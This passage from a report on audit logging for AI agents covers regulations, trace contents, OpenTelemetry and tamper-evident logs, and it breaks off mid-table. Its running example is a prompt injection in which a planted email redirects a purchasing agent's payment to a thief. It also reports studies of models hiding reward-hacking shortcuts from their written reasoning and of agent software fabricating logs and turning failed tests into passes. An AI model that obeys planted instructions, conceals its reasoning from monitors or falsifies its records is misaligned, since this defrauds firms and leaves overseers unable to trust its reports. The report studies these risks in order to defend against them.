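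People with authorised access could still alter the records. In the promotion example, AESIA suggests having an independent professional who neither develops nor runs the system capture the records. In the insulin example, it suggests that the system's own developers look after the records' accuracy and integrity. The first arrangement is better for an investigation, because a developer whose product has harmed a patient has a motive to alter the log.

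### Singapore

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework recommends limiting an agent's powers before deployment and setting points at which a person must approve its actions. It also treats identity as a basic control, and recommends that organisations extend identity management to agents so that they can track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. The licence example depends on this link between an agent and an accountable person, which the EU's logging article does not mention.

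The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) covers records in more detail, but it isn't a legal instrument. It came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The third, auditability, means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task.

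Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility for traceability among several parties. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers should configure the logs for their own setting, protect them and make them tamper-evident. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent. Users should be able to inspect what an agent did for them.

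An agent built this way would leave a much better record of the licence theft than one built to either draft standard, because the record would include the email and the call to the payment agent.

The companion report is less convincing on the state of the law. It concludes that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive, citing the OECD's AI Principles, two Chinese guidance documents and Article 12. The cited passages call for records or logs, but none mentions tamper-evidence. Regulators may well converge on all three requirements, but they haven't yet. The report's examples of companies, such as IBM and Alibaba Cloud, offer better support on tamper-evidence.

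### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the main rules on agents' records come from data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, turned its attention to agents on 8 October 2026. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) says that the regulator had approached a number of developers because some agents had reportedly evaded their safeguards. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director for technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

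On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document is not binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

The ICO's questions are more specific than anything in Article 12. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence across six themes. Under data security, the ICO asks about tamper-evident records and structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions. Under transparency, it asks about summaries after each task and audit trails showing what an agent did and with whose data. The ICO also asks how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several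 stages.

The eventual code may not turn these questions into expectations. For now, an organisation that uses an agent to handle personal data must be able to show that it complies with the law, and good logs are one way to do so. Section 62 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 specifically requires logging, but only by police and other law-enforcement authorities. More logging can also create data protection problems, because the logs themselves hold personal data.

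### The United States

Federal work on agents in the United States focuses on voluntary standards. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Bengio and colleagues also describe a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre on identifying agents, authenticating them and authorising their actions. NIST has therefore begun with agents' identity and permissions, while the EU began with what a system's log should reveal about risk, and an investigator of the licence theft would need both.

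Binding American rules come from particular sectors and states. Most of them predate agents, but they apply to a company's records whether a person or an agent does the work:

- **Securities.** Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers must keep many business records for three or six years. An electronic system must either prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing a record, or keep an audit trail from which someone could recreate the original. This is close to the duty that commercial guides wrongly find in Article 12. It would cover an agent's messages to customers about the firm's business, though perhaps not every internal tool call.
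- **Healthcare.** The Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires healthcare organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. It doesn't list the events to record.
- **Employment in California.** Since October 2025, state regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. An agent that ranked job applicants there would come under a retention period eight times the EU's minimum.

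### Who must record what

The table compares the main instruments, including China's. "Voluntary" means that no authority can fine a company merely for ignoring the instrument.

| Jurisdiction | Who records | What | How long | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring; fixed contents only for remote biometric identification | At least six months; financial firms follow their sector's rules | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I), with fines |
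| China | Network operators, including nearly every company that might run an agent | Network operation and security incidents; no list of agent events | At least six months for network logs | Cybersecurity Law binding now; Implementation Opinions not enforceable by themselves; Framework 3.0 voluntary |
| Singapore | Organisations that deploy agents | Agents' identities and behaviour, and who is accountable | No fixed period | Voluntary |
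| UK | Organisations that handle personal data | Enough to demonstrate compliance; no list of agent events | No fixed period | Data protection law binding now; call for evidence not binding; statutory code in development |
| US, federal standards | Organisations that choose to take part | Work on agent identity and authorisation still under way | No fixed period | Voluntary |
| US, securities | Broker-dealers | Specified business records, including communications | Three or six years for many records | Binding now |
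| US, healthcare | Organisations under HIPAA | Activity in systems with electronic patient information | No explicit period for activity logs | Binding now |
| California, employment | Employers that use automated decision systems | Data those systems use or produce | At least four years | Binding now |

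## What an agent's record must contain

Most of these rules leave companies to decide which of an agent's actions to record. A sensible way to decide is to work backwards from an incident. In the licence example, an investigator needs to know what the employee authorised, what the purchasing agent read, and how the thief's account number got from an email to the bank. Each answer depends on a particular kind of log entry, and if that entry is missing, investigators usually can't recreate it.

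### The events to record

| Entry | What it has to contain | What it would settle in the licence case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request, the principal, and any limits on amount, payee and time | Whether the employee allowed €5,000 for any payee or only for this supplier |
| Configuration | The exact model version, settings, standing instructions, tools and permissions | Whether a recent change made the agent easier to fool |
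| Material read | The full text of each item, its source and the time | Where the new account number came from |
| Model output | The response, any tool call it requested and any written reasoning | When the new account number first appeared in the agent's output |
| Tool call | The tool, its parameters, the agent's credentials and the result | What the payment agent sent to the bank and what came back |
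| Rule check | The rule, its version, the values it compared and the result | Whether any rule covered the account number |
| Approval | Who decided, what they saw and what they chose | Whether a person approved this payment to this account |
| Handover | Everything one agent passed to another | Whether the spending limit and the payee's name reached the payment agent |
| Memory | What the agent saved or read back | Whether the false account number could return in later tasks |
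| Outcome | What changed outside the agent, and what the agent reported to the user | Whether the fee had really been paid to the supplier |

Model outputs and tool calls need separate entries because the software may correct a parameter before carrying out a request, or a person may change an amount while approving it. With only one entry, an investigator couldn't tell whether the model, the software or the person introduced an error.

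Log entries for rule checks that pass can be very useful, but companies are often tempted to log only the checks that block something. In the licence case, the entry for the passed spending check would show that the software compared €4,800 with €5,000 but did not check the account number against anything.

The record of an approval should include what the approver saw. A manager who clicked "approve" on a screen that showed "Renew licence, €4,800" but no account number did not approve the account number.

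### A trace of the licence renewal

A reasonably complete log might record the theft as follows. Every entry also carries the trace number T-81, which marks it as part of this task. An entry's "parent" is the step that led to it.

| Step | Parent | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:00:00 | Task: employee 204 asks the purchasing agent to renew a licence, limit €5,000, no payee specified |
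| 2 | 1 | 09:00:01 | Configuration: model version, settings, standing instructions version 14, tools for email and delegation |
| 3 | 1 | 09:00:04 | Tool call: open email M-77 from an outside sender; full text saved as D-1 |
| 4 | 1 | 09:00:09 | Model output: with D-1 in the prompt, request a handover of a €4,800 payment to the account ending 3391; reasoning saved as R-1 |
| 5 | 4 | 09:00:10 | Rule check: €4,800 is below €5,000, pass; no approval needed |
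| 6 | 4 | 09:00:10 | Handover: amount and account number go to the payment agent, without the limit or the payee's name |
| 7 | 6 | 09:00:11 | Task: payment agent starts work for the purchasing agent; its own model version and settings |
| 8 | 7 | 09:00:13 | Model output: request a bank transfer |
| 9 | 8 | 09:00:14 | Tool call: transfer €4,800 to the account ending 3391, using the payment agent's credentials; bank returns "accepted", reference B-9 |
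| 10 | 1 | 09:00:16 | Outcome: purchasing agent tells the employee that the fee is paid |

Suppose the supplier complains two months later and the firm has only the bank's reference, B-9. An investigator can find it in step 9 and follow the parents back through steps 8, 7 and 6 to step 4, where the purchasing agent first requested a payment to that account. Step 4 points to the saved email, D-1, which contains the planted instruction. Step 6 shows a separate design fault, since the payment agent never received the information it needed to question the payee.

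The trace is weakest between steps 6 and 7, where the task passes to another agent. If the payment agent's software had started a fresh trace, step 7 would have no parent, and the investigator would find only an ordinary request from a trusted colleague's agent. To prevent that, the purchasing agent's software has to send the trace and step numbers along with the task, and the payment agent's software has to store them. A firm can arrange this for its own agents, but an agent run by another company may discard the numbers. The numbers also don't prove who sent the request.

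### OpenTelemetry as a working format

A firm can use the generative AI conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that writes common formats for monitoring software, instead of inventing its own field names. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Each span carries a trace identifier, its own identifier and usually that of its parent, much like the table above. The conventions add standard operation names such as `invoke_agent`, `retrieval` and `execute_tool`.

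OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers much of the configuration entry, including the agent's version, the conversation's identifier and the model's settings. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. An investigator needs to know which model responded because a request for "gpt-4" might go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The field for the model's provider is less reliable because it contains the monitoring software's best guess, which can be wrong if one company's service passes requests on to another company's model.

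The default settings leave out most of what an investigator would want. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, monitoring software shouldn't capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because this content tends to be sensitive and large. Recording the parameters and results of tool calls is also optional. With these settings, the firm's log might show that an agent used a bank-transfer tool at 09:00:14 and that the call succeeded, but not the amount or the account.

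The defaults also make it harder to link a model's output to the tool call that follows. Both normally carry the same tool-call identifier, but if the software doesn't save the output, the tool call's identifier has nothing to match.

These defaults suit engineers who want to know why a service is slow, but a firm that wants to investigate thefts has to change them. OpenTelemetry lets the firm store the content in the spans, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference in each span. It recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. However, the document has only a "TODO" where it should explain a common format for the references, so two companies' logs may be incompatible.

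Retrieved documents need special care because the optional field for them is meant to contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but not necessarily the text. If someone later deletes email M-77, its identifier won't help much in establishing what the email said.

Sampling can cause a similar loss. Monitoring systems often keep only some of their traces to save money. That is enough to measure average speed, but the discarded traces may include the record of a theft. An agent that can move money therefore needs a log of every task.

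The fields for agents and tool calls also don't specifically cover the principal, the limits on the agent's authority, rule checks or approvals. A firm can add its own fields for these, but other companies' tools may not be able to process them.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are usable but unfinished. They are labelled "Development", so names and definitions may still change. The project's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only directs readers to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the work moved there in June and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. In May, Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version.

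Greptime lists five successive versions of OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions, one of which replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the new name will miss older entries without producing an error. OpenTelemetry also tells existing monitoring software to keep using the old version by default, so a trace that crosses several systems can mix old and new versions. A firm that keeps its logs for six months or more should record which version each entry follows.

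### Decisions the organisation made

Even a perfect trace of the theft wouldn't show why no rule compared the account number with the one on file. Perhaps nobody had thought of such a rule, or perhaps a finance manager had suspended it for a month while several suppliers changed banks, then forgot to restore it. Each case would need a different repair, and the evidence would be in the firm's own decisions, not in what the agents did that morning.

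*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such decisions in the same log as technical events. It describes a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer. The bank's investigators need to know which version, prompt templates and settings were in use, who approved the release and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

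Their design has three types of entry for human decisions:

- An **approval** authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider release.
- A **risk waiver** permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An **attestation** is a statement that someone vouches for, for example that testing is complete or that the firm has a licence for its data.

Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons, the decision's scope, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. In the licence case, a waiver entry would show who suspended the rule, why, and when the suspension was due to end. An investigator could then see whether the payment was made during the suspension.

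Software can also use these entries to enforce a procedure. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the log format for a high-risk system could require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment. A missing approval would then be easy to detect, although the format can't show whether the approver read anything before signing.

Their proposal complements OpenTelemetry but doesn't replace it, because its core fields identify the model, dataset and deployment, but not the individual task or the parent step. A firm would need both kinds of record, connected by a shared deployment identifier. An investigator could then go from step 7 of the trace to the payment agent's deployment, and from there to whoever approved it.

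Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source library to show that the design works. It adds entries during training and use, and staff enter the details of each decision through a command-line tool. For requests to a running model, the library stores hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, and optionally a brief preview. This limits the exposure of private information, but a hash can only confirm that a surviving copy of the text is genuine. If no copy survives, the text can't be recovered from the hash.

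The paper shows that such a log is feasible, but not yet that it improves anyone's conduct, and it calls for field experiments on that question. It also acknowledges that an audit trail establishes the order of events without proving that one caused another. In the licence trace, the purchasing agent requested the payment five seconds after it opened the email. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the email prompted the request, but an investigator may want to test it.

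### Why rerunning an agent isn't enough

An agent may well do something different when given the same task again, so repeating the task is a less reliable test than it is for ordinary software, where it often works.

One reason is that a language model's output is partly random. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random sequence, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result. Small rounding differences between runs on busy servers can also change a word.

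Small differences add up over a long task because each response becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose a task needs 100 model responses and each has a 99% chance of matching the original. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 match is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After the first mismatch, the agent may take a different route.

By the time anyone investigates, the supplier may also have sent new emails, the firm may have updated its standing instructions, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model. Rerunning the payment agent with its real tools would risk paying the thief another €4,800.

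A safer method is to replay the task from stored data. The software gives the model the original prompt and, whenever the model makes a tool call, returns the saved result instead of contacting the bank. If the model makes a call it didn't make the first time, there is no saved result, and the investigator has to stop the replay or supply a simulated one.

Replay can still be very informative if the investigator runs it many times as an experiment. For example, they could replace the planted instruction in D-1 with an ordinary line stating the same new account number. If the agent then pays the new account much less often, the planted instruction probably made the difference. If it pays just as often, it will pay any account number that appears in an email, so training it to ignore planted instructions won't help and the firm would need a check on the payee.

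For this, the firm has to save the following at the time of the task:

- the exact prompt for each model response, including any shortened version that replaced an earlier one;
- every tool result and the full text of every document the agent read;
- the model version, settings, standing instructions and tool descriptions;
- the state of anything the agent relied on that may change later, such as the supplier's account on file.

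If the firm rents access to the model from a provider, it can't save the model itself. It could ask the provider how long each version will remain available, or use an open-weight model and keep a copy.

### How much storage it takes

Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day and each task produces 200 events, or 2 million events a day. At 2 KB per event, the log grows by 4 GB a day and reaches about 730 GB after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's and China's logging rules. At 100 KB per event, it grows by 200 GB a day and reaches about 37 TB.

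Neither amount is expensive to store. Assuming a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, six months of logs would cost about $15 a month at the smaller size and $730 at the larger. Backups and fast search would add to the cost. If the company had to keep everything for four years, as California requires for employers' automated decision data, the larger log would reach about 290 TB.

Much of the difference between 2 KB and 100 KB can come from saving the same text repeatedly. Suppose the 200 events are 100 model responses and 100 tool results, each adding 2 KB of new text, so the prompt grows by 4 KB with every step. If the log saves the whole prompt at each step, the prompts alone take up 4 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) KB, or about 20 MB per task. That averages roughly 100 KB per event, although the task produced only 400 KB of new text.

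The company can avoid most of this by saving each piece of text once and listing, for every model response, which pieces the prompt contained and in what order. Whenever the software shortens the prompt, the log should include the new version in full, because the model received that version from then on.

Searching the log is a bigger problem than storing it. Six months at this rate produces more than 360 million entries, too many for people to read. Ojewale and colleagues argue that logs this large need tools that automatically summarise entries and flag anomalies or policy breaches.

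To cut the volume, a company could decide how much to save based on what each agent is able to do. It could save everything for agents that can send money, delete files or contact outsiders, and keep shorter records for an agent that only formats documents. This is safer than saving full text only for tasks that look risky, because risky tasks can be hard to spot. The licence renewal, for example, would have looked routine. Saving less text also reduces the amount of personal data the company stores.

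### Does written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they respond. R-1 is the chain of thought in the licence trace, and it seems to be just what an investigator needs. If it contains "the email gives new bank details, so I should use those", the investigator has a very good lead.

A model's written reasoning is often useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how well an observer can do this by reading the reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitoring reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. It found the leading models at the time generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper,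 had warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in training might weaken it.

A training run at Google shows how this can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task, accidentally reached a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did not penalise the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the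 penalty caused the drop in mentions.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the percentages don't measure how often current agents act without mentioning their reasons. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But an investigator who assumed that the model had taken no shortcut unless it mentioned one would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

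According to OpenAI, its own researchers and others in the industry worry that new sources of training data, and even continued scaling (training larger models with more computing power), may make models' reasoning harder to monitor. If they are right, later models may leave more out of their written reasoning even if developers never penalise it.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning, and developers may not discover this until later. Cheng reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than all current models, but that the test didn't exist when Google released the model. Firms that had saved the model's reasoning along with its exact version could at least give those records less weight later.

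A firm should still save the reasoning if the provider makes it available, but the log should label it as text the model produced, not as the reason for the action. If R-1 mentions the new bank details, the investigator knows what to check next. If R-1 contains only "paying the invoice as requested", the email is still the most likely cause, and the investigator will need the saved prompt and repeated replays to find out whether it caused the action.

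## Making records hard to alter

The licence trace is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since the theft. The firm might want to hide that a manager had suspended a payment rule, or an intruder might want to hide a break-in. An agent with broad access might delete log files when asked to free up disk space, or when a malicious insider asks it to delete them, as in the firewall example.

Ordinary permissions can stop an agent from altering its log, but they do less against an intruder, who may gain full control of the machine that writes the log. The operator owns the machine and chooses its software, so a check on the operator has to involve someone outside the firm.

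### A store the agent can't reach

An *append-only store* accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. A firm could set one up as follows:

1. The software around the agent creates an entry as each event happens. The model doesn't write the entries.
2. The software sends each entry at once to a separate machine, using credentials that let it add entries but not change or delete them.
3. The store numbers the entry and saves it on write-once storage, which refuses changes until the retention period ends.
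4. Staff who don't run the agent administer the store.

Sending entries immediately matters because many logging systems queue them first. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls the delay between an event and its logging a "tamper window", during which an intruder who gains control quickly enough can alter the queue.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software. The best three kept an append-only log, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log.

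### Hash chains and signatures

An administrator of the store may still find a way to edit it. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256 (which produces 32 bytes), and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash.

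Suppose the ten steps of the licence trace form a chain, and someone changes the account number in step 6. This changes the correct values of h₆ to h₁₀, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the stored hashes no longer match. Removing step 6 or swapping it with step 7 also breaks the chain.

However, whoever changed step 6 can also recalculate h₆ to h₁₀ in a fraction of a second. The altered log then passes every check, unless someone else kept a copy of the old h₁₀. Deleting steps from the end takes even less work. If someone deletes steps 9 and 10, the remaining eight steps form a valid chain that contains no payment.

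A digital signature makes rewriting harder. The logging software signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. An intruder without the private key can't sign a rewritten chain. Signatures also identify the writer, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest a separate signature for each writer or organisation that adds to a shared log. But an intruder who steals the private key can sign a rewritten chain, and so can the firm, which already holds the key.

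### Protecting old entries after a key is stolen

*Forward integrity* limits the damage from a stolen key by changing the key after every entry. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed it for audit logs in 1997, and Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed the underlying theory. A simple version works like this:

1. An auditor and the logging machine share a secret key, K₁.
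2. The machine uses K₁ to calculate a *tag* for the first entry, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce.
3. It calculates the next key, K₂ = H(K₁), and permanently erases K₁.
4. It repeats this for every entry.

An intruder who takes over after step 8 of the licence trace finds only K₉. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover K₆ or make a valid tag for an altered step 6. The auditor still has K₁ and can calculate every later key from it to check the tags. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a method that also makes the earlier entries unreadable to the intruder.

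The intruder can still forge new entries from step 9 onwards. Separate tags also don't stop someone from deleting the most recent entries. Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, therefore keeps a running tag that covers all entries so far, and encrypts the older tags it saves so that an intruder can't restore one. None of this stops a dishonest operator, who could keep a copy of K₁.

### Merkle trees

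Checking one entry in a hash chain can require processing every entry after it. In a log of a million 2 KB entries, that could be about 2 GB of data, and the auditor might see a lot of confidential material.

A *Merkle tree* makes the check much smaller. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one *root hash* remains. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with a log of four records.

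*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses such a tree to detect tampering by a log's owner. Auditors require two kinds of proof from the owner.

An **inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that step 6 is among the first eight steps of the licence trace, the firm supplies step 6 and three hashes: one for step 5, one for steps 7 and 8 together, and one for steps 1 to 4 together. The auditor hashes step 6, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final value with the root. The auditor does this without seeing the other seven steps.

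Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 2²⁰ entries, about a million, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach found that their prototype needed a 3 KB proof, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

A **consistency proof** shows that today's log still contains yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The firm supplies one hash covering entries 5 to 8. If the saved root combined with that hash gives the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log sizes usually need a few more hashes, but the principle is the same.

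Consistency proofs matter because a dishonest firm could keep two logs, each valid by itself, and show one to its auditor and the other to its bank. The auditor and the bank can discover this only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore require either that the log's owner publish its roots or that the log's users pass them on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

### Anchoring the log with an outside witness

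*Anchoring* means giving the root hash to a party that the log's owner doesn't control, such as an auditor, a timestamping service that signs the hash with the current time, or a blockchain. That party receives only the 32-byte hash, which reveals nothing about the entries.

According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an anchor can prove that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time, and can reveal any later change. Records made since the last anchor can still be altered without detection. If the firm anchors its log every hour and the theft happens at 09:00, somebody may have until 10:00 to rewrite the trace.

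*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that combines most of these techniques. It is designed to record each action with eight kinds of information, including the rule checks, any human approval and the source of any delegation. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every batch, by default 100 events. It then joins each batch to the one before:

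Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of the current batch. Rₜ is the value stored on the blockchain, with a pointer to the previous value, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The events stay off the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt each one with a separate key, so a firm can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time and measured each version on 10,000 simulated events:

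| Version | Median time per event | Size per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forked logs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

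A delay of 48 microseconds is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model response. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch, which required the software to sign a blockchain transaction. Of the ten positions tested, the hash chain missed changes only at the final entry, because no later entry depended on it.

The detection rates follow almost directly from the mathematics. They show that the software works as designed, but not how well it would resist a skilled intruder. Some of the practical benefit came from the log's structured fields rather than from cryptography. A text search of the plain log for one guardrail check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct one.

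Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. Both estimates depend on assumed fees. Each anchor costs the same however many events it covers, so anchoring less often costs less. The company in the storage example, with 2 million events a day, would fill a batch every four seconds and pay about $46 a day on the cheaper network. Anchoring once a minute would reduce that to about $3.30 a day.

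*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports measurements of **PunkGo**, a system without a blockchain, built for agents on personal computers. PunkGo checks each action against the agent's permissions and records it in a Merkle tree, with a median delay below 1.3 milliseconds and a capacity of about 400 actions a second. For comparison, the company with 2 million events a day averages 23 a second. At 10,000 entries, each inclusion proof took up 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, as expected for a tree of that size.

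The two systems' delays aren't directly comparable, since PunkGo's includes permission checks and budgeting. PunkGo doesn't anchor its log yet, so anyone with full control of the computer can edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer that is normally the owner, so the log protects owners from their agents but wouldn't protect a bank from a dishonest owner.

### What a blockchain adds

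China's Implementation Opinions name blockchain as one way to make agents' behaviour verifiable. Many computers keep copies of a public blockchain, and no single one can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared it theoretically with signed summaries, timestamping services and public transparency logs, and concluded that, of these, only the blockchain lets two parties settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust.

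That advantage is real but limited. The paper acknowledges that hash chains and write-once storage are enough for a firm's internal audits, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two firms that have already agreed on an auditor. It didn't test any of these alternatives, so the comparison is based only on argument.

An outsider using a blockchain to check a firm's log still needs to know which account on it belongs to the firm, and has to get the log entries from somewhere else. If the firm loses the entries, the blockchain record proves only that some log once existed.

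A firm that doesn't want to trust a single timestamping service can send its root hash to three, so that a forger would have to corrupt all of them. This would probably be enough for the licence renewal, since the firm, its bank and its supplier already have contracts in which they could name the services.

The Opinions don't specify a type of blockchain. On a *permissioned* blockchain, only approved members keep the ledger, so it works much like a group of named witnesses. If the only members are a platform and its subsidiaries, the blockchain adds very little protection against tampering. A ledger whose members include customers' banks and independent auditors would be much harder to falsify.

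### What a sealed log can't prove

Hashes, signatures and anchors do not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's software and making the software write false records. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

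A sealed log can also be incomplete even if no one acts dishonestly. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests.

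Overloaded machines can lose entries too. In stress tests on Linux systems, Zhao and colleagues found that QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. These tests logged low-level system activity, which is far more frequent than an agent's tool calls, so an agent's log should be easier to keep complete. A firm should still test its logger at peak load.

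Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography can't show whether a log is complete. Suppose the payment agent makes two payments and logs both. If it also made a third payment without logging it, the log and its hashes, signatures and anchors would be identical, so nobody could tell from the log alone whether the third payment happened.

Logs also have to be audited because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering otherwise goes undetected. Reading the entries isn't a good substitute for comparing them with another source. Dai and colleagues gave three AI models 115 records with one careful alteration each, along with the unaltered originals. The most reliable model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

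### Getting a second record

The best remedy is a second record from a party that took part in the action but isn't controlled by the agent's software. Dai and colleagues built one by placing a separate logger both between the agent's software and the model and between the software and the machine it acts on. They then compared this record with the agent's own, treating entries missing from the agent's record as possible omissions and entries found only there as possible fabrications.

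In a test with all rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless quirk in how the software handled a run's last result.

In a harder test, an AI model that had been given the rules tried to add fabrications that the method would miss. All 35 attempts that re-used a genuine sentence from the record went undetected. A stricter version of the method, which let each genuine sentence count only once, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one coding agent.

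Both the traffic with the model and the activity on the machine had to be logged. In another experiment, the agent's software changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the traffic with the model contained the same false results as the agent's record. The logger on the machine side had saved the failed tests' exit codes, which exposed all 11 false results.

The person who runs the second logger could falsify its records too. As a check, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched. A firm would have to ask for such copies before the provider deletes them.

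For payments, the natural second witness is the bank. It could sign a receipt for each transfer that includes the amount, the receiving account, the time, the reference and a hash of the request it received. The payment agent's software would store the receipt in its log, and the bank would keep a copy. In the licence example, other parties could contribute evidence too:

| Outside party | Record | What it could expose |
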